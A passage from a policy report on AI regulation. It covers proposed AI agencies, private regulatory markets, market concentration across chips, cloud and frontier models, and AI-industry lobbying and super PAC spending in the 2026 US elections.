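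They also want to replace improvised decisions by the president's officials. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An agency with published rules and procedures would make such private bargaining harder and give courts and legislators a record to examine.

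But the Civil Aeronautics Board and the AEC were expert agencies too. To avoid their problems, Congress could leave promoting the industry out of an AI agency's duties and let it exclude new companies only on safety grounds. A broad remit might also help, since the agency would depend less on the goodwill of a few AI developers, but it could give the agency conflicting goals. A demanding safety test may protect the public but cost more than a small developer can pay, and the AEC's record suggests that an agency with two missions will favour whichever seems more urgent.

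Recruitment would also be difficult, as it was for nuclear power in the 1950s. The people who best understand the most advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them. Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a new agency wouldn't inherit a staff with old loyalties, but it might hire people with similar ones.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency supervises it. The campaign group Better Markets has found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI version with no agency behind it would be like Boeing employees certifying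 the company's aircraft without FAA oversight.

### Money and advocates for the public

A protected budget would have helped the AEC's safety researchers, who lost funding to the development of new reactors. It might also have helped the FAA, which still had too few engineers after the crashes. A legally required fee on every large developer could fund an AI regulator, so that neither the companies nor an annoyed legislature could easily cut its budget.

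Drug companies have paid fees to help fund the FDA's reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the fee program every five years. The fees have paid for more reviewers, but the negotiations give companies a regular opportunity to bargain over how the agency works. Setting the fees by a permanent formula would avoid this, though the formula could become outdated as the industry changed.

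A public advocate is an official who represents ordinary people in a regulator's proceedings. Many American states already have one to argue for household customers when electricity companies want to raise prices. This addresses the problem Olson described, because the advocate gets a salary for doing what no single customer has enough reason to do.

But an advocate without access to documents would have achieved little at the AEC, which refused to show the experts' warning even to a state governor. The environmentalists who defeated the AEC in 1971 had a right to sue. To be useful in AI policy, an advocate would probably need the right both to see companies' test results and to sue the regulator. Even these rights might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, since Boeing hadn't given the FAA its most alarming simulator result.

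### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that AI companies buy regulation from competing private firms. Clark works at Anthropic. A legislature would set goals, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. The government would license private regulators to develop ways of meeting those goals, and would audit their results. Every company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators could write rules and impose penalties, or build new tools. One that oversaw banks, for example, might use AI to sample transactions automatically.

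Hadfield and Clark's proposal tries to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail, but leaving the details to industry lets companies make decisions that elected politicians should make. Under the proposal, politicians would keep control of the goals, while competition would encourage investment in better methods.

Private regulators would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, who were Boeing's own employees. But companies would still choose and pay them, and would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licences of regulators that get bad results. That works for common harms, such as fraudulent payments, because the government can count them, but it works badly for rare disasters. A useless regulator whose companies together had a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year would still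 have about a 77% chance of a clean record after five years.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use game theory to study how a government should pay such regulators. In their model, AI companies race to develop a valuable product, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Suppose it makes a company 1.5 times as fast, with a 40% risk of losing everything. Ignoring the cost of safety work, if both companies in a race are reckless, each expects 0.9 times what it would get if both were careful. If only one is reckless, it wins the race unless disaster strikes, and expects 1.8 times as much as it would by staying careful. Each company therefore has a reason to skip safety work, even though they would be better off if both were careful.

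A good regulator can remove that reason. If it catches a reckless company with probability *d*, and a company that gets caught earns nothing, cheating against a careful rival is worth

1.8 × (1 − *d*)

This falls below 1, the value of staying careful, once *d* is above about 44%. But good regulation costs more than bad regulation, and the government can't easily tell which kind a private firm provides. AI companies can tell, because in the model they see how much effort their regulator makes before they decide whether to be careful.

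Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch can cause regulation to fail. If a regulator invests in good detection, companies notice and behave carefully, so the regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. It loses what it spent and has no reason to invest again, so the companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. A regulator then earns money by deterring recklessness. Suppose the payment is *g*, good detection costs 1, and the government discovers a missed violation with probability *q*. If companies respond to the quality of regulation, a good regulator earns *g* − 1 and a bad one earns *g* × (1 − *q*) on average. Good regulation pays better only if

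*q* × *g* > 1

With a payment of 2, the government has to discover more than half of the violations that bad regulators miss. Larger payments make up for weaker monitoring but can lead to too much regulation when risks are low.

Bova and colleagues find that a regulatory market balances these dangers better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how large the risks are. Their model leaves out capture and assumes that an outside government sets the payments and can force companies to use a regulator. They ask whether AI companies might buy the new regulators, but leave the question open. Private regulators would still depend on honest and competent public ones. In the formula above, an official who ignored violations as a favor to a future employer would lower *q*. If it fell from 60% to 40% while the payment stayed at 2, bad regulation would become more profitable than good regulation.

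### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system of private regulation. A developer that met a private body's safety standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. The government would authorise and oversee several of these bodies, which could compete on cost and methods. Regulation would cover a company's research and internal practices as well as its models, so that the rules don't become outdated whenever a new type of model appears.

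A developer could refuse to join, and one that joined could favour an undemanding certifier. The government would have to withdraw authorisation from lax certifiers, much as it would have to withdraw licences under Hadfield and Clark's plan. Giving up lawsuits over misuse also weakens a check that works even when the regulator is captured. People could still sue over other harms, but courts might take years to decide which harms involved misuse.

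Congress made a similar bargain with the nuclear industry in 1957. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and companies wanted the government to cover another $500 million. Senator Clinton Anderson amended the insurance bill to require public hearings and published safety reports. The Atomic Energy Commission disliked these requirements but accepted them because it wanted the bill to pass. AI developers who want protection from lawsuits might likewise accept outside inspection or public test results, but a government that granted the protection first would have much less to bargain with later.

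## Measuring concentration in AI markets

A company is hard to regulate if a country can't do without it and nobody else can supply the same thing. How closely AI companies fit this description depends on the part of the industry. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips, and three companies take most of the spending on cloud computing. A few developers train the most capable models, and many more firms build applications on them. The leading companies are growing very fast, but several are losing market share.

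### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Four firms with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopolist gives 100² = 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated, so a market at the 1,800 threshold is as concentrated as one with between five and six equal firms.

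Authorities mainly use the index to screen mergers. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. Merging the two smallest firms in the four-firm example would add 400 points. Under the guidelines, authorities presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated.

The index doesn't measure how easily a new rival could enter. Its value also depends on what counts as the market, which makes a big difference in AI.

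### Chips and memory

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* reports that one firm has 95% of an AI processor market in which 108 companies compete. A 95% share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 9,000.

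These figures probably overstate Nvidia's control over computing power. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and until recently was their only direct buyer, so a count of chip sales can easily miss them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of these chips. Estimates of computing power are rough, however. Most of those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

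Nvidia's position is very strong, but it faces growing competition. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts its data-centre sales at $107.6 billion in a single quarter, of which $60.1 billion came from the biggest cloud companies, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. The commentator Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in late October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, and Oracle became the first big cloud company other than Google to offer them. However, Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training models to running them.

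Nvidia has lost the most market share in China, where American export restrictions keep out its most advanced chips. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia shipped 34% of AI chips there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 28%. A year earlier Nvidia had shipped almost twice as many. But these two shares alone contribute 34² + 28² = 1,940 to the index, so the Chinese market is still highly concentrated.

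Nvidia depends on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Any of these suppliers could demand a larger share of the profits from AI. These bottlenecks are also useful to governments, because proposals to monitor AI chips would be much harder to carry out if hundreds of factories could make the chips.

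### Cloud computing

Most developers rent at least some of their computers from cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group on worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. About a dozen others had around 1% each. The squares of these shares add up to roughly 1,360, which is about as concentrated as a market with seven equal firms and well below the American threshold.

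The top three companies' combined share of the cloud market rose from 61% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In 2026 it fell to 61%. Amazon lost three percentage points of market share in a year, but its quarterly cloud sales grew from $33 billion to $46 billion because the whole market grew by 55%.

These figures include a lot of computing unrelated to AI. For AI chips alone, concentration has increased. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The index also depends on how that share is divided. The five companies would contribute about 1,000 points if they owned equal amounts, but about 2,700 if one owned 51% and the others 5% each.

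National markets can also be more concentrated than the world market. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Two shares of 30% alone add 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The CMA also found that less than 1% of customers changed provider each year, so a smaller rival would struggle to win many of them even with lower prices.

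### Frontier models and applications

At the end of 2023, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI models, Microsoft had 30% and Google had 7%. If OpenAI and Microsoft count as separate companies, their shares contribute about 2,400 points to a concentration index. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and sold access to its models. Counting them as one company gives 69² = 4,761, nearly twice as much. The index therefore depends heavily on how one treats partnerships.

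In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It estimated that OpenAI had 50% in 2023 and Anthropic 12%. The market leader had changed within two years, but the top three companies still contributed about 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and its survey leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT is far ahead, with 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

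The models are closer in quality than the revenue shares suggest. Korinek and Vipra looked at the November 2024 standings of a public leaderboard where people picked the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55% of the time. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every rival a year earlier. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to its head start and point out that habit makes it hard for a competitor to win customers over.

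Applications are the easiest layer to enter. Menlo estimated that start-ups took 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. But these firms usually rent their models from companies that also sell applications, and Google and Microsoft build AI into office software that their customers already use. Suppliers can also favour some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company could likewise favour its own models and applications over its customers'.

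### Ties between cloud companies and developers

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In January 2025 its staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers' revenue and rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of each partner's investment on that partner's cloud services.

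The FTC's staff raised three concerns. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could make it costly for OpenAI or Anthropic to switch to another cloud company. They also gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors couldn't get. The staff described these as possible effects and didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

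The CMA reviewed the same partnerships under British merger law. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control of it, so the merger rules didn't apply. It had already decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside the rules. Microsoft had hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. The CMA treated that deal as a merger but cleared it.

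Opponents of intervention find some support in this record. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, published by Truth on the Market, points out that regulators have investigated for years without demonstrating lasting market power or harm to competition. The legal scholar Barnett (2026), who is not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*, also finds little basis for antitrust action on generative AI so far. But when the CMA decided that it had no power to review a partnership, it left open whether the partnership was harmful. Its cloud investigation reached a firmer conclusion in July 2025, when the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

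Some of the ties have loosened without any order from a regulator. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to strangle it. By April 2026 the two companies had renegotiated their deal, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and by October OpenAI was planning to buy chips from Google. A developer that several suppliers want as a customer can evidently end its dependence on one of them, but it may then come to depend on another. Parekh reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power involve Google's chips, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main competitors.

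### The money going to a few developers

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. In February 2026 it announced a round of $110 billion, about 17 times as much, with money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. In the same month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The companies can spend the $140 billion from the two 2026 rounds, but not their valuations. A valuation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, so it reflects what investors expect.

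Much of this money comes from companies that sell to the developers. When Nvidia invests in OpenAI, part of the investment may come back as orders for chips. Nvidia also helps finance the smaller cloud companies that buy from it, although Tunguz reports that Nvidia has tightened the terms. A supplier that is also an investor can influence which of its customers grow, and market shares don't reveal that influence.

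The developers still depend on larger companies for most of their computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and found that frontier developers used less than half of it. Epoch AI expected the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow quickly over the next few years.

Investors have also funded new competitors. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked third in the world. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. Very few people can spend that much, though, and xAI stayed independent only until 2026, when SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it.

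### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. This matters to the argument about waiting because a natural monopoly tends to become more concentrated over time, whatever the firms' market shares are today. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the government should act on AI markets soon, partly because a company that has already taken over the market would be better able to fight regulation. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the market for models is competitive and likely to stay that way.

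Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI: perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion a year to run its models for customers, and $13 billion in revenue in 2025. One company could serve all these customers for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion together because each would have to train its own model. That is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but the waste is small. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each would earn $6.5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, so the second company would have a good reason to enter.

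The number of equal companies that such a market can support, if prices don't change and there are no other costs, is

*n* = (*R* − *V*) / *F*

where *R* is total revenue, *V* is the total cost of running the models and *F* is the cost of training one. With these figures *n* is (13 − 5) / 1 = 8.

Korinek and Vipra expect concentration mainly because *F* is growing so fast. Spending on computing power for the most advanced models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If *F* kept tripling while revenue and running costs only doubled, the market could support about five companies after one year and two after three years. If revenue and running costs also tripled, it could still support eight. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster.

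Goldstein and Salib's best answer is that a competitor doesn't have to match the newest model. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and about a year and a half later the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics point out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

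Chinese developers have continued to release open-weight models that are only months behind the best. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its o3 model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who waits six months pays less than a third of the price for the same quality.

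Falling prices don't prove that a market is competitive, because a monopolist whose costs fell 13-fold would normally cut its prices too. Profit margins are a better test. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which suggests intense competition. But they also point out that in many online platform markets, rivals lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors charged monopoly prices. One would therefore expect low margins today whether the competition lasts or ends in monopoly.

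The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both describe competition between models as fierce and think the chip market is much more concentrated. Neither thinks AI has strong network effects like those of social media, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Korinek and Vipra think user data gives popular models a modest advantage. Goldstein and Salib doubt this, because developers now improve their models mainly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. They add that customers have different tastes, so a programmer might prefer one company's model and a mathematician another's, and some people will pay for both.

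The main disagreement is over how much a short lead is worth. If a six-month-old model is good enough for most customers, competitors with cheaper models will hold down everyone's prices. But the leading developers earn billions of dollars even though free models are available, so many customers evidently think the best models, or the services around them, are worth paying for. Korinek and Vipra add that a lead would be worth even more if it set off an intelligence explosion.

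Open-weight models may also do less to spread power than their low price suggests. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that open-weight models won't prevent concentration if the best models keep their lead, or if making money from a free model takes a lot of capital. A small firm can download a model for free but still be unable to afford the computers to serve a million customers. Developers can also stop releasing free models if their business changes. Meta could give its early models away because it earned its money from advertising.

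Goldstein and Salib make a strong case that nobody will have a lasting monopoly on models that are slightly behind the best. Their case is weaker for the newest models, and they don't try to make it for chips or cloud computing. They also leave out most of the effects of one company operating in several layers of the industry. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications. It could use its strength in one layer to gain an advantage in another, even if its share of each was modest.

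Even if a monopoly emerged, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing at first. They fear that controlling prices would discourage innovation, and they cite economic research suggesting that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from a new invention for a while. That is a reasonable argument about prices and quality, but it doesn't address Narechania and Sitaraman's political worry that a monopolist would be harder to regulate later.

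### From market share to political influence

The market data only partly support the claim that capture becomes more likely while society waits. Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated between 2024 and 2025. But the big three's share of cloud spending fell in 2026, and OpenAI had already lost its lead among business customers to Anthropic. Still, nearly all these companies have grown enormously, and a company can pay for political influence out of its revenue even while its market share shrinks.

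Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have political power despite strong competition. By 2045, the world economy is worth $672 trillion a year, and four AI companies each have annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition is so strong that each keeps only 1% of its revenue as profit. None can overcharge its customers, and wealth may be more equally spread than it is today. Goldstein and Salib still call the companies immensely powerful. Each would make $100 billion a year in profit, so it could spend $1 billion a year on politics with just 1% of its profits.

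A market split equally among four companies has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. So few companies could organise easily, but only on matters where they agreed. Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many customers as possible, while Google wants those customers to buy its chips instead. AI companies might all oppose a tax on data centres and still fight one another over licensing.

Even a monopolist may stay out of politics, or lobby hard and lose. AI companies have the money to influence policy and often have few rivals, but market data can't show whether they used those advantages or whether doing so got them the laws they wanted.

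## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

American law requires companies and political committees to report some of what they spend on politics. AI companies and their investors now report spending much more than they did two years ago, and several of their most expensive election campaigns in 2026 failed. But a lot of spending never appears in these reports, and the amounts alone don't show what the money achieved.

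### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

A company that lobbies the federal government must report every quarter roughly how much it spent and which issues and bills it lobbied on. It doesn't have to disclose what it asked for. The reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, most public relations, and grants to universities and think tanks.

According to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a tally of company reports by the nonprofit watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their average spending therefore rose from less than $800,000 a month in 2024 and 2025 to about $2 million a month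 in the first nine months of 2026.

These are small sums for large companies. The quarterly total for all three equals about 0.007% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one recent quarter. The companies could easily spend many times more if Congress came close to passing a law that would cost them billions. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and about half of them aim to reduce its harms.

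The total also combines spending by companies that disagree, since some favour more oversight. If one company spent $1 million supporting a reporting rule and another spent $1 million opposing it, the total would rise by $2 million even if the two campaigns cancelled each other out.

Companies that lobby the European Union estimate their own annual lobbying costs in a public register. In October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the register to calculate that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers hundreds of companies and associations, and includes lobbying on subjects such as privacy and competition as well as AI, so it isn't comparable with POGO's figure for three companies.

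### Two rival networks

Companies and rich individuals can also try to influence who gets elected. They mostly do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs have done most of the AI-related election spending, and they support different laws.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, started in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the network's main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together. The network wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its super PACs include Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates,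 and American Mission, which spends on Republicans.

Public First began a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants tighter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears, because a gift that pays for policy work frees other donations for campaigning.

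The two networks are closer on policy than their fights suggest. Both support some safeguards, especially for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First Action, would accept preemption of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law.

People who distrust Leading the Future fear weakening capture, but Public First raises suspicions of entry-blocking capture. Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who think Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business.

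*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counted, in late October, over $29 million in spending by groups that promote AI and $21 million by groups sceptical of it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that isn't true of the elections. Olson's theory would predict a much bigger gap between the two sides, but a few wealthy donors made up much of the difference. Anthropic employees, including Amodei, gave about $3.2 million of the donations to Public First from named people, so the campaign for tighter rules depends partly on the wealth of one frontier developer.

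Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 election. The center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, includes gifts to both camps and to "dark money" groups, nonprofits that can spend on politics without naming their donors. The total counts donations, which far exceed what the super PACs spent on candidates.

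Dark money makes it hard to tell who funds Public First. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, its Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million by the end of September 2026. About three-quarters of that, $15.4 million, came from Public First Action, and the public cannot see which people supplied it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency.

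Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, but where the money goes is less clear. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint accusing American Mission and Think Big of using shell companies to hide whom they pay. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two companies that were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

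Federal records also leave out spending on state elections, although states have passed many of the AI laws that companies dislike. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that super PACs had put over $20 million into state races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google.

### The example of crypto

Leading the Future openly copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a huge sum, helped friendly candidates in both parties, and attacked a few opponents heavily. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on races for 67 seats in Congress. They put $40 million into the race against their biggest target, Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto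 is a good way to end your career".

Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. CNBC attributes the law to Fairshake's campaign, and AI investors evidently hoped for a similar result. But the same election also produced a president who favoured crypto, so the law might have passed without Fairshake's money.

### The New York primary

The two AI networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law. Leading the Future supported the final version of the law, which the governor had weakened, but still opposed Bores because he had pushed for a stricter one.

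Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of this against Bores, and Public First spent the rest in favour. Transformer's later figures put Public First's spending at $15 million, which would bring the total to about $23 million. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) also counts other groups that want AI safety rules, and gives $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. By any of these counts, the AI groups supporting Bores outspent those opposing the campaign by roughly two to one.

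Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. In total, outside groups and donors spent more than $40 million on the race, the most for any House primary in this election cycle.

After defeating Bores, Lasher told the AI companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, while Public First had spent more than half of its federal campaign money supporting him.

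Nobody knows how Bores would have done without either network, but the attack on him attracted money to the other side. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that Leading the Future was a particular reason he donated. A week after the primary, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days. The group's organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that attack supporters of regulation.

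### Safe seats and close races

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and one had lost. Every candidate supported by Public First except Bores had won. A super PAC can get a high success rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway, so these records don't show that the spending changed the results.

In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026), an independent researcher who tracks political spending by technology companies, separates competitive races, where money might matter, from the rest. White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rates it a toss-up or as only leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if the polls are close. In the other races, a super PAC that helps the favourite is backing a safe or likely winner, and one that helps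 the other side is backing an underdog.

Crypto and AI super PACs spent money in 171 contests, of which 105 were safe bets and 44 were competitive. The competitive contests received 72% of the money and the safe bets 18%. Because most of the contests were safe bets, a count of victories mostly measures those. Fairshake, for example, announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

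News reports often combine crypto and AI spending into a total of $250 million. According to White, crypto super PACs spent $170.5 million of this and AI super PACs spent $79 million. The most expensive defeat involved only crypto money, with $64 million spent in a failed attempt to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

Outside the Democratic primary in which Bores ran, AI money helped the two parties almost equally. In total, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic total includes roughly $23 million that the two networks spent on that primary, because spending for or against Bores counts as help for one Democrat or another.

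After New York, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Leading the Future's largest bet was the $5.2 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who in July had taken over the South Carolina Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate, called her "Data Center Darline", and an advertisement claimed that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign in return for a lack of regulation. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

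The table lists seven close races on which the two networks spent money. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), with a later total for South Carolina from Citation Needed. Some of the money went to the primaries for these seats.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
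|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Graham (Republican) | none | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | none | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) | none | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | none | $960,000 for Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
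| Colorado, 8th district | none | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | none | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. But the Democrat won all six races that had a Democratic candidate, whichever network was on that side. (In Nebraska, Ricketts's main opponent was an independent.) A national swing against Republicans explains the results at least as well as voter opposition to AI money does. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists spending only by crypto groups. So Graham might have lost even if the AI industry had spent nothing on his race.

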